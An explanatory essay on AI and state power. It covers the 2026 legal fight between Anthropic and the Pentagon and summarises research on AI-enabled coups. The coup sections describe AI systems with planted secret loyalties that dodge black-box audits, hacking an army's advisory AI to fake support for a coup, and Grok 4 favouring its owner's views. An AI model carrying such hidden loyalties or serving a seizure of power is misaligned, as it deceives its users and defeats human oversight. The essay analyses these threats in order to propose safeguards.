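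The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain, offers further protection. In 2023 it ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police had found through facial recognition after he protested peacefully and alone in the Moscow metro. Russia had already left the court's system, but the ruling's reasoning binds the countries that remain.

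If a domestic intelligence service decides that the organisers threaten national security, the AI Act's bans no longer apply, and the service's powers depend on its own country's law. That law could allow the service to use AI to study the organisers' contacts, movements and messages, and the nurse might appear in the results because she had shared their leaflet. She would probably never find out, so she could not ask a court whether the organisers were a real threat.

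## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides how a government may use AI

US surveillance law leaves large gaps, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set two limits of its own. It refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by labelling Anthropic a risk to national security. The two have been in court since March.

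### From a contract to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed more than its ordinary terms, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI got agreements of the same size that summer.

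The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

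Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, traded drafts by email for three months. The tone was polite, but the Pentagon became suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude, and Michael has not identified anything the company did to stop it.

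On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

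### Amodei's argument and the Pentagon's

Amodei's case against mass surveillance starts with data that agencies can get legally. A phone's location on one evening, a public post or an entry on a voter roll reveals little about a person on its own. Analysts could always combine such data into a profile, but they had time to do this for only a few people. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei argued that AI can do it for anyone, automatically and on a massive scale. Senator Wyden later read this warning to the Senate. In the emails to Michael, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

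The cost of computing supports him. Suppose an agency holds about 15,000 words of records, or 20,000 tokens, on each of roughly 260 million American adults. At GPT-6 Luna's price, a model could read all of it for $520,000 and write a 500-token profile of every adult for another $65,000. The total is about a quarter of the $2.3 million that ICE could pay for a year of Tangles and Webloc, though the agency would also have to pay for the data.

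Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Its objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. Amodei said they might one day be necessary, but that Claude could not yet make lethal decisions reliably.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions to those in the law. In its view, voters choose a president, the president appoints a secretary of war, Congress and the courts set the limits, and a company decides only whether to sell its product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's best evidence for this was a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines.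 Anthropic meant this as flexibility, since it was offering to make exceptions to its own policy. But an officer would be right to object to having to call a company for permission during an attack.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, while Amodei was describing profiles made from data that government lawyers believe agencies may buy without a warrant. If those lawyers are right, an "all lawful uses" clause permits the profiling he feared. If the Pentagon had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the Pentagon's main objection was to a company setting them.

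### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump wrote on his social network that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

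That last order, taken literally, would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised the order.

Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the office that manages federal employees cut off Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The Pentagon prepared its formal documents after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

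The contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a day's revenue by the autumn. The label was a bigger threat. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what it would mean for them, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 if the full measures stayed in place.

The Pentagon had trouble doing without Claude at first. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, citing CNBC. By September it was close to replacing them. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that officials were moving the classified work quickly and had begun deploying other companies' models, tuned for military use.

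### Two laws and two judgments

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to designations under each law go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March. National Law Review compares the definitions that the cases depended on.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
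| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

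In California, Judge Rita Lin held that "adversary" and "subvert" refer to hidden attacks, such as malicious code from a foreign supplier, and not to a company openly arguing about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contains no such explanation.

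Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects speech. She followed the usual steps for such a claim:

1. Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern, namely how far the government should go in using AI.
2. The government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Michael's own assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk, and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling".
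4. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech, and it failed. Anthropic's terms had been in force for years without anyone calling them a security risk.

She left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read the newer law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation because it deliberately changes how the product works. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant under this law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a national security risk, according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's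 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two courts seem to have had different views of what Anthropic can do. In the California record, the limits on military use were only a contractual promise. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before they use it. After that, the company can't change the model, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. Katsas was concerned with an earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model and can build refusals into it. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial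 version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But testing reveals refusals of that kind, so they are less alarming than a model that obeys until a battle begins. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, but they offered no evidence that it had tried.

The two laws are worded differently, which explains why one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the judges disagreed about speech. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment while the Pentagon kept trying to buy from it, and concluded that the refusal of a contract term had caused the exclusion. Lin took the continued negotiations as a sign that nobody really feared sabotage. Each conclusion is reasonable for the measure that court was mainly judging. A department might well exclude a supplier after talks fail. But Lin alone was also judging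 the orders for the Treasury to stop using Claude and for contractors to stop trading with Anthropic altogether, and it's much harder to see why a failed military contract required those.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She would have read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words beside it, sabotage and malice, to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Lawyers at National Law Review think the ruling could reach ordinary products, because a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or send updates, also has the power to deny or change a service. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*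 (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, preferably with all its active judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026) agrees in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress had discussed the threats it had in mind. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court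 has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, because the company's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. That seems to conflict with RedState's account of the appeals court ruling, according to which Anthropic allows weapons development but forbids lethal autonomous weapons.

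### What the other developers agreed to

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. Under the part of the agreement that OpenAI published the next day, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a limit on surveillance a few days later.

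xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems, according to press reports in February. Google reached its own classified agreement in April. The Information reported that it includes language about surveillance and weapons but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. In May the Pentagon announced that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies that would also supply its classified networks.

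| Company | General rule | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it offered) | Most military uses allowed | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control |
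| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No published limit | No published limit |

OpenAI describes its limits as stronger than the contract's wording makes them. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company lists "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" and no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the contract's published clause on weapons restricts only what law or Pentagon policy already restricts, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. OpenAI has answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not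 loosen the limits. It also says that it runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved, and that this makes it hard to put a model inside a weapon.

On surveillance, the amended wording comes close to what Anthropic had asked for and covers data bought from brokers. The word "intentional" leaves a gap, because an agency that searched millions of Americans' records for foreign spies could say it had not set out to watch Americans. Anthropic was worried partly about information that nobody had meant to collect. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

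The Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI but punished Anthropic for similar ones. It may have done so because OpenAI accepted the principle first and presented its limits as an application of the law, or because the Pentagon was angry with Anthropic for arguing in public, as Lin found. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, and other briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

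### Who decides when a model can be released

The government can also affect what companies sell to everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and briefed officials before letting outsiders use it. While one part of the administration was defending the supply-chain label in court, the White House was talking with Amodei about how to work together on Mythos. The press reported that the National Security Agency had started using it. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment".

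On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

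An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. A company can decline a voluntary review, but it now knows that officials can take its best product off the market for nearly three weeks. There is a good reason for some kind of review, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software can help criminals as well as defenders, and 30 days would give defenders time to fix them.

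Outsiders can't see how officials decide. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must prove, how long officials have to answer and where to appeal. Without such rules, an official could delay a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has refused a military contract, and a court would struggle to tell which. No public evidence shows that the dispute with the Pentagon led to the June withdrawal, but the same administration was pressing Anthropic in both cases.

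### A check on the state or a private veto?

A human analyst can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. The first argument for Anthropic is that when AI replaces these analysts, the company that supplies the model is one of the few parties left that can refuse. Anthropic openly refused two uses and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its refusal also drew attention to a gap in the law that most voters had probably never heard of.

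However, it was a weak check. The Pentagon found replacements within months. Even if the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's terms, the company could not have seen how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. Anthropic can also change its terms at any time. It gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and it has had public investors to satisfy since its shares began trading in November.

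The Pentagon's case is strongest against a hypothetical company whose chief executive opposes defending an ally that Congress has voted to defend, and trains the only sufficiently good model to refuse the work. Voters can't remove the executive, and soldiers may depend on the model. The company would also interpret its own terms. No statute defines "mass surveillance", so someone at Anthropic would decide whether, for example, searching a million travel records for a terrorist's contacts counted as mass surveillance. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". When only a handful of companies can build such models, their terms of service could come to matter more than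 many laws, which would concentrate power in those companies.

The harder it is for a buyer to go elsewhere, the more a refusal to sell amounts to a veto. In February 2026 the Pentagon had at least three other developers willing to sell to it, as Hegseth himself said, so Anthropic was only declining a sale. Mythos is a better example for the Pentagon's side, because officials kept seeking access to it even after labelling Anthropic a security risk, presumably because no one else offered an equivalent. The objection to a private veto would become much more serious if one developer pulled far ahead of the others.

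So far the government has had more leverage than Anthropic. In less than four months, it excluded the company from military work, told every other agency to stop doing business with it, threatened to compel it to supply Claude, and forced it to take models off the market. Anthropic survived because a judge blocked the broadest measures and because its other business was growing very fast. It was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public. After seeing this, a smaller supplier would probably accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposed.

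Both sides say the law should set the limits, and Congress could write them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The bill that would require a warrant to buy Americans' data would remove much of the need for a contract clause on surveillance, and it would bind every agency, whichever company's model it used. Congress has less to build on for autonomous weapons. The main American rule on how much human judgement a weapon requires is a Pentagon directive, which the department can change without a vote in Congress.

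## The AI-enabled coup: how a few people could seize power without supporters

Anthropic objected to Claude controlling lethal weapons on its own because Claude was not yet reliable enough. Weapons that reliably followed their commander's orders would raise a different problem, because they could not refuse to take part in a coup the way soldiers can.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a few people in which AI does what human supporters used to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, so they argue from past coups, trends in AI and invented scenarios. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood at about 10%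 over the next 30 years, but there are no data from which to calculate this.

### How a minority takes over an army

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies. Elected leaders can also seize power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop them. Political scientists call this an executive coup. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example.

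A military coup can succeed with only a few battalions. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing Power* (2014), which Davidson summarises in the interview. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they try to join whoever is going to win, and each one's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Before a coup, even soldiers who hate the government obey it, because they expect their colleagues to arrest them if they don't.

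The plotters have to change that expectation. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to come true. Some plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, as long as those soldiers didn't know how many others agreed with them.

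After a coup, the new rulers still need other people to run the country. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

### Three conditions that would make supporters unnecessary

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions under which AI could take the place of these supporters.

One way to seize power without supporters is to use an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which developers have trained to put that person's orders above other considerations. A head of state could ask for this openly. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads the armed forces to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. As commander-in-chief, the president insists that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which should come first if the two conflict.

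It would be hard to write a good rule for which orders military robots should obey. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each call the other's orders illegal, and a robot may have only its commander's account of events. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the text of the US Constitution might not forbid an army of robots loyal to the president, although such an army would clearly defeat the Constitution's purpose.

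Another condition is a secret loyalty, where someone deliberately gives an AI system a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The system would pass its tests and work normally until that person or group needed it. The authors worry most about the leaders of AI companies. At present, a chief executive would need employees' help to build in a secret loyalty, and any of them could report it. If AI systems had replaced those employees, no other human would have to know, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

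The remaining condition is exclusive access to AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning political strategy or persuading people. A company might keep its strongest model for internal use, or a government might restrict access to it for security reasons. A few people would then have better advice and tools than anyone who might oppose them.

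Each condition makes the others easier to reach. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey only him can order them to build secret loyalties into AI systems without human witnesses. If he also has exclusive access to the best AI researchers, he can hide those loyalties too well for outside auditors to find. A president with the same access could use it to plan how to get obedient systems into the army. Secretly loyal systems that manage a company's computers could also give one person exclusive access to its strongest model.

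### How many AI workers a developer could run by 2030

By 2030, the authors estimate, one AI developer could have the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. Even 5 million would be almost four times the 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces. The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- AI systems will get as much work out of each unit of computation as a human brain does. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
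- The developer will be able to afford between a million and 10 billion copies. Together with the figures for the brain, this implies about 10²³ operations a second in total.
- Each copy will work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 hours of an average American worker.

At the low end, 10²³ divided by 10¹⁷ gives a million copies, which work as many hours as 5 million people. The top of the range is 10,000 times higher only because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by that much. The estimate also leaves out differences in skill, and a million copies of a mediocre planner might not produce a good plan.

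In late 2026, AI is already better than people at some demanding work, such as proving certain theorems, but it can't yet replace a company's staff. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November that public models completed half of its harder software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, twice the share in March. A chief executive who dismissed all the researchers today would soon have trouble developing new models, so the company still has to employ people who could report a secret loyalty in a model. At the present rate of progress, AI could replace those researchers within a few years.

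Governments have adopted AI quickly, but mostly as a tool for their existing staff. More than 60% of US federal employees use it daily, according to IAPS's *AI Integrity*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that AI models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. In most of these jobs, a person still takes the final step and can refuse.

### What refusal is worth

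Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each would comply with a probability of 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The president would fail about seven times out of eight, even though every single commander would probably obey.

Now suppose that 20 copies of one AI system command the units instead, and that the system has a 90% chance of accepting the order. Copies of the same model usually respond to the same order in the same way, so the chance that all 20 comply could be near 90%. It might be somewhat lower because each copy would have different information about its surroundings.

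Human commanders don't really decide independently, as Singh's account shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plotters convince the commanders that the coup has already won. If they do, each commander complies with a probability of 0.99, and if they don't, with a probability of 0.765. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all 20 comply is now

0.6 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.4 × 0.765²⁰ ≈ 0.49

| How the 20 commanders decide | Chance that all comply |
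|---|---|
| Each independently | 12% |
| Each according to who seems to be winning | 49% |
| As copies of one AI system | Up to about 90% |

A coup may not need all 20 commanders either. It may be enough for two to act while the other 18 stay in their barracks, so the simple calculation exaggerates how well human commanders protect a country.

One general who openly objects to a coup can convince the others that it will fail. If the generals were replaced by 20 identical copies of an AI model, none of the copies would be likely to break ranks first. A plotter with private access to the model could also test it many times, rewording an order until the model obeyed, without the risk of arrest that comes with rehearsing a coup with a general.

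Using identical copies of a model can also help defenders. If engineers succeed in training the model to refuse to help with coups, all 20 copies will probably refuse. The outcome then depends much more on how that one model is trained and who controls it.

### Routes for a president, a general and a chief executive

A head of state could seize power most easily, because he already has the legal right to give many orders. Davidson thinks a president who got robots openly loyal to him into the army wouldn't need secret loyalties or a brilliant strategy. He could ignore one court ruling after another, and if people protested, he could send the robots to clear the streets. He would probably use as little force as possible, to keep looking legitimate. In another scenario in the report, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools breaks into the army's robots, disables some and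 uses the others to impose martial law.

A general attempting a coup has troops but no right to rule, so has to convince the other officers that the coup has succeeded. The report imagines an army in which most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few officers with advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that the whole army supports the coup. This serves the same purpose as announcing the coup from a captured radio station, except that the AI sends the message privately to each officer, who already trusts it. This route doesn't require robots, so it may become possible earlier than the others.

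A chief executive starts with neither troops nor legal authority. Companies have very rarely organised coups, though an American fruit company once helped arrange one in a much poorer country. Davidson knows of no arms maker that has tried. He thinks this is because soldiers operate the weapons and several companies supply them. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a developer far ahead of its rivals might supply most of the AI.

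The executive could then use secretly loyal systems that the military had bought, or build a private force. In the report's scenario for a private force, a company automates all its work, earns trillions of dollars, and fills its factories with robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones to attack officials. Building a private force seems the least likely route, since it requires the most advanced technology and a government that doesn't interfere as the factories are built.

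These plotters don't need perfect control of the AI. Davidson points out that a president who wrongly believed the robots were loyal could still use them to seize power, then later lose it to them.

### Where surveillance comes in

Surveillance could help with all of these routes, and some of it requires only AI that already exists. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could have every opponent's taxes and business permits checked for mistakes, and leave supporters alone. Each resulting prosecution might be lawful, but together they would remove the people most able to resist.

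Surveillance could also make commanders less likely to refuse. With 50 short messages per person per day, as assumed earlier, using GPT-6 Luna to read the messages of everyone on active duty in the US armed forces would cost about $160 a day. If a leader used the results to replace the officers most likely to refuse, and this raised each commander's probability of complying from 0.9 to 0.99, all 20 would comply 82% of the time instead of 12%, assuming they decided independently. No one has shown that software can identify these officers reliably, and in a democracy the leader would need an excuse to remove them. But leaders have long used purges, and better information would make them more precise.

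Once a coup has begun, its opponents need to find out how many others oppose it. A ruler who can read their messages can arrest the first organisers before anyone else hears from them. Facial recognition seems to have reduced local unrest in China, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work against resistance to a coup.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that a powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with a government, including people who had never said so directly. Software can already find open critics, but inferring hidden disagreement is harder.

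### Which actors Amodei fears most

Amodei's essay ranks the actors that might use AI to seize or extend power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing system of mass surveillance. Democracies with leading AI companies come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people, but Amodei thinks AI could bypass these because so few people are needed to operate it. He places undemocratic countries with large data centres third, since their governments could seize the centres. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

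He still wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defense, but only where it doesn't make them more like their autocratic opponents. His main worry about autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", which is the same problem described in the refusal calculation.

Amodei's ranking suits his business, since it puts AI companies last and the government of his Chinese competitors first. Some critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition. But Amodei does include AI companies, though he calls it "somewhat awkward" to name them, and he has also said he is uncomfortable with how much power has gone to a few company leaders "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who look at individuals rather than whole institutions, put the leaders of AI projects among the three greatest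 dangers, alongside heads of state and military officials. A chief executive could get the means to attempt a coup from a company that was never meant to provide them.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. Whatever the cause, a widely used model was favouring one person's views without disclosing this to users. Users noticed this fairly easily, but a deliberate secret loyalty would be designed to go unnoticed.

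Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models in three sizes to see how well auditors could find a secret loyalty. Each model would encourage extreme acts that helped one politician, but only with certain users. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that were not. The researchers then examined the models from the outside, using five ways of questioning a model and an automated auditing tool.

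Questioning never revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might have one, and it also failed when the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, up to 17% of the main models' answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the method. Without the politician's name, the automated tool could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

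The 10% and 17% rates apply to single answers, and an auditor needs only one clear admission. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 30 answers revealed it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that a dangerous secret loyalty would most likely serve one of about 25 people, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, with perhaps 500 to 2,000 less likely candidates inside the companies. An auditor could ask 30 questions about each of the 25 with only 750 questions in total.

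Such a test would catch only some loyalties. In the versions hardest to detect, the rate was 3% or zero even when the auditor knew the politician's name. The researchers also checked suspicious answers against the behaviour they had trained into the model, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A more capable model might also recognise the test and hide its loyalty.

Auditors do better with access to the training data or the inside of the model. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI system read samples of the training data, it found harmful examples even where they were rare, although it also raised more false alarms. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which tools for examining a model's inner workings could uncover hidden objectives, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. In all of this research, the researchers had created the loyalties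 or objectives themselves, and Lamerton and Roger's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The results show that questioning a model without such access is a weak test, but they don't show how often a full inspection would succeed on a frontier model.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical defences. Those defences only help if somebody wants to use them. *Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the American think tank FAI, points out that the executive branch has every reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for loyalty to itself. Congress, the courts or an independent body with access to the government's own models would have to audit for loyalty to the executive.

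### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments set rules for how AI may be used, enforce them with technical safeguards, and make sure several groups have enough information and power to intervene. The last column of the table lists who could undo each main measure.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
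| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI staff carrying out illegal orders | The developer, or a customer who insists on a different version |
| Divide command of military AI among several officials | One person controlling enough force for a coup | The head of state or the defence ministry |
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One company's secret loyalty spreading through the armed forces | The defence ministry, or a developer far ahead of its rivals |
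| Let outsiders audit models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | The company that controls access |
| Log changes to models and require several people to approve them | Tampering by insiders, including top executives | The executives themselves |
| Share strong models with auditors, legislators and several parties | Exclusive access | A company or government that keeps them secret |

The paper also suggests an off-switch that works even if the AI doesn't cooperate and, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Under such a ban, only human soldiers could put down an uprising, so they could still refuse orders when refusing matters most.

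Some developers have taken first steps. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, instructs it to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military, where such a refusal would matter most. Anthropic also gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. This resembles the advice to share hacking abilities with defenders first, although Anthropic alone decided who counted as a defender.

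Armies may not want AI that can refuse orders, because an officer in battle needs to know that a weapon will work. The Pentagon had the same worry about Claude. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow for human-like disobedience. An AI that refused only narrow kinds of orders, such as firing on its own country's parliament, would interfere less with ordinary fighting than one told to judge whether every order is legal. But plotters could try to disguise an attack on parliament as something else, and the AI might have no independent way to check.

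### Would rivals and military caution be enough?

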